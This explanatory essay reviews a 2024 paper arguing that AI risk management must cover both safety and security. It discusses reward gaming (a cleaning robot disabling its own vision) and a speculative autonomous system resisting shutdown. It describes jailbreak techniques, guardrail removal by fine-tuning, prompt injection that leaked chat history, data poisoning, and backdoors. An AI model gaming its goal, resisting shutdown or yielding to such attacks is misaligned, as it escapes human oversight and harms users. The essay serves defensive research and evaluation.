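# The argument that AI risk management must cover both safety and security

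## What does the paper argue, and what does it mean by safety and security?

Broadly, researchers and practitioners in AI safety try to keep AI systems from causing harm, while those in AI security try to keep attackers from corrupting the systems, stealing from them or using them for other purposes. In May 2024, a group of 25 researchers published *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, arguing that anyone who manages AI risks should consider both aims and be explicit about which one they are addressing. The two fields developed separately and use some of the same words for different things, so a plan based on only one of them can seem complete but overlook some risks.

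Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and Prateek Mittal of Princeton University wrote the paper with 22 coauthors, many of them also at Princeton. They were responding most immediately to a weakness in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers fit these models with guardrails, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. The usual guardrail is extra training, in which the developer collects a large set of requests the model should refuse, then adjusts the model until it refuses them. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs are also guardrails.

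By 2023 several research groups had found ways around AI models' guardrails. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model ignore its guardrails. Some jailbreaks put the forbidden request into Morse code or a Caesar cipher, others translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, and others add a string of characters chosen by an optimisation program. Qi, Mittal, Henderson and colleagues had also shown that further training could remove a model's guardrails, even when the user doing the training meant no harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested current systems with widely accessible jailbreaks in weapons development and hacking. Some resisted, others had numerous vulnerabilities, and multiple leading models fell short of a standard that FAR.AI describes as minimal.

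The other prompt for the paper came from governments. Britain and the United States had both just founded an AI Safety Institute, and the paper called clear thinking about safety and security "particularly urgent" for the work the institutes were about to begin. Their name left unclear whether their job included defence against attackers. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute. The US government was also taking advice on what AI safety ought to cover. *FINDINGS RECOMMENDATIONS AI Safety* (2024), from the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), draws on a meeting of 5 March 2024 and on statements by ten experts, including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and coauthor of the safety and security paper.

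### The two objectives

Safety means preventing a system from harming people or things outside it. If a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian in poor light and hits her, that is a safety failure, even if nobody intended it. Security means protecting the system itself from attack or exploitation by malicious actors. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker adds doctored pictures to the data used to train the car's software so that it makes mistakes the attacker chose. This is a security failure even before any car is on the road.

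One event can involve both safety and security. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes how researchers altered the look of a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The attack was on the software, but it could injure people at the junction.

The argument also relies on two other terms from security. An adversary is someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail and can change tactics in response to defences. Fog can cause a car crash, but it isn't an adversary because it has no intent and doesn't adapt when the car gets a new camera. A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause a failure, and with what access, knowledge and goals. A chatbot developer might worry about a member of the public who can only type into the chat window, or about someone who has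 a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Someone with the weights can change the model itself, so a guardrail that stops the chat user may be useless against them. Without a threat model, readers can't tell which of these people the developer had in mind when calling the system "safe".

Under safety, the paper groups problems that researchers have mostly studied without considering an adversary. A system may face conditions unlike those in its training, or give a wrong answer with high confidence. People may rely on it too much, like the lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The paper also includes the more speculative worry that a highly autonomous system might resist its operators' attempts to shut it down.

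For security, the paper uses the three classic aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Researchers have extracted long verbatim passages of training data from commercial chatbots. In early 2024, one of these researchers showed that planted instructions could make Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce a link that sent the user's chat history to an attacker when clicked. Integrity means that nobody tampers with the system or its data, for example through poisoning. Availability means that the service stays usable. An attacker can flood a model with dummy requests or send it inputs designed to use up as much time and energy as possible.

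The paper classifies jailbreaks under integrity, and much of its case rests on that choice. A guardrail exists for safety, but keeping it intact when people are trying to break it is a security task. Suppose a model refuses every plainly worded request for help with a weapon. It meets the safety field's goal only as long as users ask plainly, and the most worrying users won't. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in the title of a 2023 essay, "Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones". (Alignment here means training a model to act in line with human values, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests.) The paper states more generally that security can be a precondition for safety.

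Testers can measure safety and security separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators give a system ordinary hazardous prompts, then rework those prompts with known jailbreak techniques and submit them again. A prompt's hazard category describes the harm that might result, and its attack category describes the jailbreak technique. The benchmark treats baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as "related but separate system properties", so a high score on the ordinary prompts does not show how a system behaves under attack.

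### Rival definitions

The paper's definitions were one proposal among several. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early account of the field, Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that nobody attacks. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. Security appears near the end, in a list headed "Related Problems in Safety", as a single question about what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. The misuse of AI to hurt people is a separate entry, under "abuse". The 2016 paper therefore treated security as related to safety but left it to others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the accident problems with real-world cases and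 looked for aspects that the existing frameworks did not adequately address.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined machine learning (ML) safety much more broadly. It divided the field into four problems, three of which include security matters. "Robustness" includes resistance to adversaries. "Monitoring" includes detecting malicious use and finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger. The paper's example is a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. "Systemic safety" covers cyberattacks. The paper also gave a technical reason for treating these problems together, which is that a system that withstands a clever adversary might also cope better with highly unusual events. Two of its four authors, John Schulman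 and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper, so the disagreement over where safety ends was evidently not just between rival camps.

Some people in security nested the terms the other way round. In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, Thacker (2023) used "AI security" as the overarching term and placed safety within it, defined as preventing a model from "saying harmful things". He listed alignment separately, as "Prevent AI from killing us." Red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for failures before others find them, had also become ambiguous. In his list it meant testing a model's safety, which leaves out theft of the model or its data.

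Others wanted to keep the two terms separate. In *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits argued that safety and security "are not interchangeable" and need different kinds of assessment. But the firm was setting up a practice that would combine methods from both, which is close to what Qi and his coauthors recommended a year later. People also disagreed about how much "safety" alone should cover. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), Albergotti reported that the term had expanded from human extinction to include algorithmic bias and the diversity of generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told him that projects so different should have different names.

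The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official vocabulary today. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code. At first sight this matches the paper, in that safety concerns harm done by the system and security concerns interference with it.

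The paper treats resistance to jailbreaks as part of security, whereas the glossary seems to treat it as part of safety. The glossary defines jailbreaking as the use of prompts that bypass safeguards (its word for guardrails), and it counts withstanding malicious users as part of "robustness", which it defines as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. Both classifications are defensible, but an official who asks a developer for "security testing" could reasonably expect jailbreak tests under the paper's usage, and only tests against hackers and leaks under the glossary's. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) is one of several later attempts to define the boundary, which is still far from settled.

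### Separate money, separate headings

The paper points to two American research programmes as evidence that the split between safety and security affects who funds what research, as well as how people use the words. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science, opened a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. It offered $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and give rigorous evidence that the system achieved it, in operating conditions that were realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic". Accepted notions of safety included robustness, resilience to rare extreme events and reliability under human error. But the call also stated that "research on securing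 learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". Read literally, this would allow a project on cars that misread stop signs because of snow, but not one on cars that misread them because a vandal had added stickers.

In 2019, DARPA took up this problem with a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which funded defences against attacks that deceive machine-learning systems. The agency complained that existing defences worked against specific attacks chosen in advance but failed against others. It wanted broader defences and suggested the immune system as a model.

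These two programmes are good evidence of a division of labour, but weaker evidence that the people involved had two separate concepts in mind. DARPA introduced GARD as a response to an "acute safety challenge", and its programme manager, Hava Siegelmann, said that machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived". An exclusion in one call for proposals may also only mean that the funder expected someone else to pay for the excluded work. The split didn't keep individual researchers apart either, since Bo Li, a coauthor of the paper, acknowledged support from both the National Science Foundation and GARD. The exclusion does show that a large programme with "safe" in its title could leave out adversaries altogether, and that a reader would learn this only from a sentence well down in the text.

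The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that also housed the American AI Safety Institute, separates safety and security differently. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as two of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. This separation does no harm, because an organisation that follows the framework has to consider both.

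### What the paper does not ask for

The paper does not propose merging the fields of AI safety and AI security. It lists problems for each, deliberately avoiding overlap to show how their outlooks differ, but acknowledges that real problems often belong on both lists. It offers a "unified reference framework" without insisting that everyone adopt its definitions, and says the discussion is worth having "even if others disagree". An agency could keep the wording of Bengio and colleagues and still meet the paper's practical demand by stating, each time, whether resistance to attackers is in scope.

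The paper covers fairness, privacy and copyright only in a short appendix. The authors acknowledge that fairness and privacy overlap with safety and security, since an attacker can deliberately make a system biased, and a chatbot can reveal personal data by accident or because someone extracts it. They leave fuller treatment to others. That is easy to defend in a paper about two fields, but it carries a risk if governments treat safety and security as the whole of AI risk. When Britain and the United States began to present AI safety mainly as a security matter in early 2025, experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) said a narrow definition might drop ethical concerns such as bias in automated decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope in 2026, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had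 covered.

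## How do the two fields think about threats and test for them?

Because their aims differ, the two fields measure failure differently. Safety researchers usually ask how often a system fails in the situations it will ordinarily meet, and try to reduce that rate. Security researchers ask how badly an adversary can make it fail. Qi and colleagues link the first approach to the standard mathematical problem of minimizing average loss, and the second to that of minimizing worst-case loss.

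### Average loss and worst loss

Take software that names the road sign in a photograph. The usual safety approach corresponds to this formula:

min E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is a photograph and y is the correct name of the sign in it. The model is f, so f(x) is the name the model gives. L is the loss, a number for how bad that answer is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, the average loss over the photographs the car is likely to take, with common scenes counting more than rare ones. "Min" means that the developer adjusts the model to make this average as small as possible. With a loss of 0 or 1, the average is the error rate.

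The security approach adds an opponent:

min E[max L(f(x + d), y)], with d limited to allowed changes

The new symbol, d, is a change that an adversary makes to the photograph. "Max" means that the adversary picks the allowed change that causes the greatest loss, and the developer must make the loss small despite that change. The formula still averages the loss over photographs, but it uses only the worst change for each one. This is called a minimax problem.

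Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formula to train image classifiers. They let the adversary change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount, so that a person would still see the same picture. To find a damaging change within that limit, they repeatedly nudged the pixels in the direction that increased the loss. They then trained the network on the altered pictures, a method called adversarial training, which tends to lower accuracy on unaltered ones. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, and their network for small colour photographs was right 46% of the time.

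The limit on d is a threat model in mathematical form. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change within the limit will fool the model. This guarantee is strong, but it doesn't cover changes outside the limit. A sticker on a stop sign alters a few pixels by a lot, so a network that resists faint changes across the whole image may still misread the sign.

Developers of language models mostly train their guardrails for the average case. Qi and colleagues point out that refusal training minimises the average loss over the requests the developer collected. This works well for similar requests, but an adversary can send very different ones.

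### A fault that occurs once in a million times

The paper illustrates the difference with a fault that occurs once in a million ordinary uses, but that an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger every time. An engineer with records of ten million ordinary runs would expect to find about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. The same records would be almost useless for predicting failures once someone looks for the fault on purpose. The paper therefore calls estimates from past data "less fruitful" for security.

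Researchers have since measured something close to this in language models. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question thousands of times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times.

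Some answers were too rare to count even this way. The researchers therefore altered each model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was to produce each one. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million times. They then had another model rephrase the request in 25 ways that were not meant to trick Phi-4. The most effective wording raised the probability to 19%. Sending that wording ten times would give roughly an 88% chance of at least one harmful answer.

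An automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and most of the models were small, so these figures may not hold for today's leading systems. They do show that a little effort can turn a one-in-a-million failure into a common one. The failure rate without an attacker still matters. Angell and colleagues note that a model failing once in a million requests will produce about one harmful output a day if it receives a million requests a day.

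### Comparing two defences

The two ways of counting can favour different products. Suppose a developer has to choose between two guardrails for a system that receives a million ordinary requests, plus some number of attacks. Defence A fails on 1 in a million ordinary requests and on every attack. Defence B fails on 50 in a million ordinary requests, but on only 10% of attacks.

| Number of attacks | Expected failures with A | Expected failures with B |
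|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 54 | 55 | 55.4 |
| 55 | 56 | 55.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 150 |

If k is the number of attacks, A fails 1 + k times and B fails 50 + 0.1k times, so A fails more often than B when there are 55 or more attacks. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would choose A, because without attacks it fails once and B fails 50 times.

Security specialists would distrust even this calculation, because it treats the number of attacks and their success rate as fixed, while attackers adapt to what they find. If each attempt on B has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead a tenth of the known techniques always work, attackers will soon use only those and tell others about them. Either way, B's failure rate under attack could climb towards 100%, at which point B is worse than A however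 many attacks there are. Success may also attract more attackers.

The sum also weights all failures equally. Fifty rude replies to ordinary users and fifty usable weapon recipes would both count as 50, although an attacker can choose which to ask for.

B's resistance still has some value. If the developer closes an account after a few suspicious requests, attackers get fewer tries and the 10% may hold for longer. But the developer then needs evidence about the whole system and how attackers react to it, which a single test of the guardrail can't provide.

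### Why one attack can discredit a defence

Security researchers often lose most of their confidence in a defence as soon as somebody finds a single adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, that gets past it. This follows from the worst-case formula, in which one allowed change with a high loss is enough to set the maximum, however well the model handles the others. Claims about safety measures are usually about averages, and one more failure in a million trials moves the average by one millionth. A safety measure can therefore fail occasionally and still be worth having, as with a smoke alarm that misses one fire in a hundred.

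Unlike freak accidents, attacks can also become more common once they are publicized. After somebody publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it.

For the same reason, surviving a test is weak evidence of security. It shows that the testers' attacks failed, but a better attack may still succeed. One example is adversarial logit pairing, a defence for image classifiers that Harini Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018. It trained a network to give similar scores to a picture and an attacked version of it. Kannan's team reported that the defended network still classified 27.9% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 1.5% for the earlier method of Mądry and colleagues.

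Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced that figure to 0.6%. They had full access to the network and used a standard attack, mainly running it for longer. The inventors' test code let the attack take 20 steps by default. Accuracy dropped significantly at 100 steps, and Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 1,000. They made the network give the wrong answer they had chosen in 98.6% of cases. The defence seems to have made damaging changes slower to find without removing them. The inventors replied that their figures came from different networks, which they had not released.

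### A broken defence that still helped

A year later, the same defence also turned out to be useful for degraded pictures that nobody had tampered with. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested how image classifiers cope with such pictures. One test used 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and electronic noise, each at five levels of severity. The other used sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes very slightly, for example by tilting or getting brighter. A reliable classifier should give the same answer throughout a sequence, but one common network of the time changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when only the scale of the picture was changing.

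Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversaries, on a version of the sequence test with smaller images. The network changed its prediction 41% less often than the comparison network, and the order of its top five predictions changed about 40% less. They wrote that the defence's "unclear value" against adversaries was not a decisive reason to dismiss it.

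Qi and colleagues cite this result to argue that people should judge a guardrail separately for accidents and for attacks, and shouldn't call it useless just because someone has broken it. The 2019 evidence for the defence is fairly narrow. The figures measure how steady the network's answers were, not whether they were correct. They also come from one publicly available network, which used smaller pictures than the ones Engstrom and colleagues attacked.

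Later work suggests that not every defence brings this benefit. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) presents evidence that greater resistance to adversarial changes does not imply greater resistance to common corruptions. Conversely, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites a proof that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. These findings support the recommendation to test for both kinds of robustness.

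Researchers may also run worst-case tests for reasons other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against a real attacker as one of three common motives. It also treats resistance to attack as a measure of progress in itself, because an adversary can often make a classifier with superhuman accuracy do no better than random guessing.

### Language models fit the formula badly

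Researchers can at least define the worst-case problem for image classifiers. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this is no longer true for large language models (LLMs). Researchers have not agreed on which changes an attacker is allowed to make. A jailbreak may be a role-play, a string of gibberish or a long conversation, and an attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model. Even "any input that produces harmful text" is too loose a definition, because it would include asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence the user has just typed.

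The loss is also hard to define. A wrong label on a picture is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly use another language model to classify outputs. That model can make mistakes, and attackers can fool it. Without an agreed loss or set of allowed changes, a computer can't search properly for the input that maximises the loss. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still found more damaging inputs than automated methods did.

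Many jailbreak tests therefore measure something between the two formulas. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, measures the success rate across a list of known jailbreak techniques, but the next attacker may use one that isn't on the list. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones. They think average-case vulnerability may be falling while worst-case security has "barely improved".

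For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with precise rules. They also report the opposing view that researchers should tackle the full problem, since real attackers don't accept artificial limits. Both positions seem reasonable. A narrow test lets researchers see whether one defence is better than another, but a developer whose product passes it still can't promise customers that the product is secure.

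### The two lists of problems

The paper sorts typical research problems into a safety list and a security list. It divides the safety list into qualities that a system needs before people can safely use it and principles for operating it. It groups the security list by confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| List | Group | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe usability | The system meets conditions unlike its training; its confidence doesn't match its accuracy; it invents facts; it meets a goal in an unintended way; nobody can explain its decisions |
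| Safety | Safe operation | People use a general chatbot for medical or legal advice; they trust it too much; operators lose control of a highly autonomous system |
| Security | Confidentiality | Attackers find out whether a person's record was in the training data, or extract the developer's hidden instructions to the model |
| Security | Integrity | Attackers jailbreak a model, poison its training data, or hide instructions in text that it reads |
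| Security | Availability | Attackers poison the data so heavily that the finished model is useless, or overload a working model |

The entries require different evidence. To check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a tester can gather all the answers it gave with 90% confidence and see whether about 90% of them are right. To check whether the hidden instructions are secret, she has to try to extract them, and a single success shows that they are not.

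The appendices add a few items, including auditability on the security side, which means that an owner can find out what a system has been doing even when someone tries to conceal misuse. Content made by AI appears on both lists. Under safety, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and under security, a detector should work even against someone trying to evade it. The security list has no group for day-to-day operation, although passwords and software updates matter a great deal in ordinary computer security. According to the paper, researchers have rarely examined such matters for AI.

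The appendices don't fully separate safety from security. The longer safety list mentions jailbreaks under robustness to new conditions, although the main text treats them as a security problem. An agency that used the lists to divide work would need to check for such items, or each team might assume the other was handling them.

The paper also acknowledges a grey area between ordinary users and adversaries, occupied by people who provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun. Its example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users soon goaded it into posting racist messages. Many of them probably only wanted to see what would happen, but like adversaries, they chose their inputs to get a bad result and built on what worked.

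The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that this grey area is large. A user who rephrases a refused question may only think the model misunderstood. If she tries 25 versions and keeps the one that works, she has searched for the worst case on a small scale, without meaning any harm. A sensible test of a public chatbot would therefore include persistent and mischievous users as well as polite ones and professional attackers.

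### Do probabilities suit accidents but not attacks?

According to Qi and colleagues, probability models typically work well for accidents if there is enough data, apart from the occasional rare surprise, and work less well for attacks. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give reasons to doubt the first half of that claim. They begin with the standard calculation of risk:

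R = the sum of fᵢ × cᵢ over all possible events i

Here fᵢ is the number of times a year that event i occurs, cᵢ is the damage each time, and R is the total expected damage per year. A fault that happens ten times a year and costs £1,000 each time adds £10,000 to R, as does one that happens once a century and costs £1 million.

An analyst using the formula has to list the possible events and estimate how often each will occur. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on language models because they are too new and too complex. Even without adversaries, nobody can list everything that a general-purpose chatbot might get wrong, and adversaries who adapt make the problem worse. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf also objects that software failures are systematic, not random.

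Gutfraind and Bier instead propose more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and military science, most of which need no probabilities. They divide them into five categories:

- **Structural strategies** build in protection, for example by adding safety margins or making a system hand over to a person when something looks wrong.
- **Reactive strategies** detect trouble early and contain it.
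- **Formal methods** are set procedures for finding risks, such as working backwards from a possible failure to its causes.
- **Counter-adversarial strategies** include decoys, deception and unpredictable patrols.
- **Long-term strategies** spread decisions over time, for example through a series of prototypes.

Several of these would help against both accidents and attacks. If a developer checks a model's output with several different filters, one may catch an error that another misses, whether the error was accidental or deliberate. The evidence that the catalogue works for AI is still thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite an earlier study that applied it to one system that answered questions from a collection of documents and sometimes made things up. In that study, 15% of the strategies were judged highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%.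 The study didn't cover security. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping protections can introduce new failures, as they did in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

They see some use for probabilities. They expect estimates to become more useful as developers gather data, and their catalogue includes choosing between actions by estimating how likely the outcomes are.

For some narrow questions, that data already exists. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would miss but that would appear after release. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful output, then looked at the few questions with the highest probabilities. Those probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of questions grew, so they could extrapolate to larger sets. From 900 questions, they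 forecast the probability for the most dangerous question among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Those requests were attempts at misuse, so probabilities can work for some attacks. But the attackers in the experiment were simulated and didn't learn from refusals. The researchers also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their questions to the model. Such a forecast could help a developer plan for many people trying similar things, but it would be much less reliable for one determined person who keeps changing tactics.

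Other researchers assign probabilities to whole cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, which is a set of probabilities in which some depend on others. Its inputs include the attacker's chance of success at each stage, the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack. The model calculates the expected loss per year, both for attackers who have the best current AI and for attackers whose AI gets top marks on the relevant tests. Analysts can argue about each number separately, which they can't do with a vague warning. But if attackers find a new route, analysts have to change the network's structure as well as its numbers.

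The paper's rule is therefore too simple for both accidents and attacks. Before relying on a probability, an analyst should check whether anyone can list the relevant events and whether past frequencies are likely to continue. Adaptive attackers make both conditions unlikely to hold, but a new product can do the same if millions of people use it in ways its developer never tested.

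## What do nuclear power, aviation and medical devices show?

Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and medical devices have had to deal with both accidents and attacks for decades. Qi and colleagues use all three industries as precedents for AI, though some support the paper's argument more strongly than others.

In *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), the computer scientists Burns, McDermid and Dobson called a system safety-critical if its failure could do people immediate, direct harm, and security-critical if its failure could enable others to harm people or make that easier. By this test, a car's brakes are safety-critical. The lock on a gun cabinet is security-critical because, if it fails, someone still has to take the gun and fire it.

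Some AI failures are classified differently under the 1992 test and the paper's definitions. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon in reply to a plainly worded question, Burns and his coauthors would presumably call this a security matter, since the answer helps someone else do harm. Under the paper's definitions it is a safety failure, because nobody has attacked the chatbot.

Safety engineers took longer to consider attackers. Paul (2015) wrote in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering "traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour". He thought the 11 September 2001 attacks and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had changed that.

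### Nuclear power

Nuclear safety and nuclear security developed in response to different fears. Until 1986, governments mostly treated reactor safety as a national matter. The Chernobyl accident that year spread radioactive material across borders, and by 1997 states had adopted four conventions on nuclear safety. Security began with the fear that someone might steal uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. A convention on protecting such material came into force in 1987. In 2005, after a rise in smuggling and the attacks of 2001, governments extended it to nuclear facilities and adopted a separate convention on nuclear terrorism.

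This history comes from *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which two groups of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote in 2023. The advisers point out that the security treaties, unlike the safety treaties, require states to make certain acts crimes and to search for missing material.

The two fields also prepare for the worst in different ways. For safety, the plant's operator works out a "design basis accident", which the regulator reviews and the plant must survive without an unacceptable release of radiation. For security, the government, which knows more about terrorists than an electricity company does, sets a "design basis threat". This is a threat model in the paper's sense. It describes the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their number, weapons, explosives and help from insiders.

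Radioactive sources in hospitals and factories show what can happen when people think only about accidents. Experts long regarded the most radioactive sources as "self-protected", because anyone who picked one up would receive a dangerous dose. They thought it was enough to keep people from wandering too close. But the danger doesn't deter a thief who is willing to die, and the prevailing view changed only when terrorism increased.

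Safety and security measures can also interfere with each other. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) gives several examples. A barrier that slows intruders also slows staff responding to an accident or escaping from one. Guards may take a firing position from which they could hit equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Other measures help with both, such as the thick containment structure around a reactor, which holds in radiation and protects against attack.

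Security staff also depend on what safety staff know. To decide which rooms need the strongest protection, security staff must find out which equipment a saboteur could use to release radiation. The 2023 advisers say that for complex plants, only safety experts can identify that equipment.

Neither report describes a nuclear disaster caused by having different people handle safety and security. The advisers call the separation "necessary and useful" for the period when governments were building up nuclear security. By then there was already extensive guidance on safety but little on security, so a single programme might have neglected security, the newer subject.

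By 2023 the advisers thought it was time to bring safety and security closer together. They recommended that governments consider both when drafting laws, that operators develop one culture covering both, and that the agency replace its differing glossaries with a single one. Qi and colleagues attribute these recommendations to the agency itself, but the advisers' report carries a note that its opinions are not necessarily those of the agency or its member states.

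In 2009 a task force imagined merging the IAEA's safety standards with its security guidance, but the two series were still separate in 2023. A follow-up, *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024), collects the agency's existing advice for regulators on how safety and security interact at power plants. The nuclear precedent supports coordination and also gives a reason to strengthen the weaker field before joining it to the stronger one.

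### Sharing techniques with rivals

Nuclear operators learn from each other's accidents, so safety benefits from openness. Security depends partly on secrecy, because a description of a plant's defences is also useful to an attacker. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist and coauthor of the paper, studied how this difference affects cooperation between rivals in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). According to Qi and colleagues' summary of his findings, the United States often found it more feasible to share safety techniques than security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

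Permissive action links, Ding's best-known example, complicate that summary. These coded locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, so they belong on the security side, yet the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic idea in the 1960s. In the 1990s it decided against helping China with similar locks. Ding explains such differences partly by how complicated the technique is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a sophisticated lock requires engineers from both countries to work together, and they may reveal much more than how the lock works. They also need to trust each other, which usually takes years of contact.

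RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It suggests that the two countries may do better to discuss risk-management procedures and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical matters. RAND's main worry is that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable. This can apply to safety techniques as much as to security ones, so safety may not be easier to share than security in the case of AI. For example, the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is closely related to the training that makes it follow instructions well.

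Clear definitions alone can't secure cooperation either. China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing about ten years ago. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, competition between the two countries has since derailed official engagement on the subject. NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026.

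### One word for two ideas

The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* can each mean either safety or security. Qi and colleagues warn that this could mislead negotiators. American officials might propose an agreement on "AI safety" that they intend to cover attacks as well as accidents, and be surprised that their counterparts, who are used to other fields separating safety from security, expected it to cover only accidents. Conversely, a Chinese official might have hackers in mind when agreeing to cooperate on *anquan*, while the American official is thinking of chatbots that make things up.

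China's AI Safety Governance Framework shows how unstable the translation is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second edition, released on 15 September 2025, as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the authorities published it in Chinese and English together, so "Safety" in the title is the official choice. But they released it during a national cybersecurity awareness week. The first edition, from 2024, listed adversarial attacks and model theft among AI's "inherent safety risks", although both would count as security problems in the paper.

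English accounts of the framework's second edition differ on whether to use "safety" or "security". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official announcement as saying that the framework deepens consensus on "AI safety, ethics, and governance". Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) has "AI security, ethics, and regulation" in what appears to be the same sentence. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" even in the framework's title. That page still contains the words "ChatGPT said", so a chatbot may have chosen the term.

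The title of a Chinese standard for generative AI uses the word *anquan* twice. CSET's American translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, translates the word first as "security" and then as "safety", so the English title begins "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements". CSET's introduction describes the standard's aim as "safety and security".

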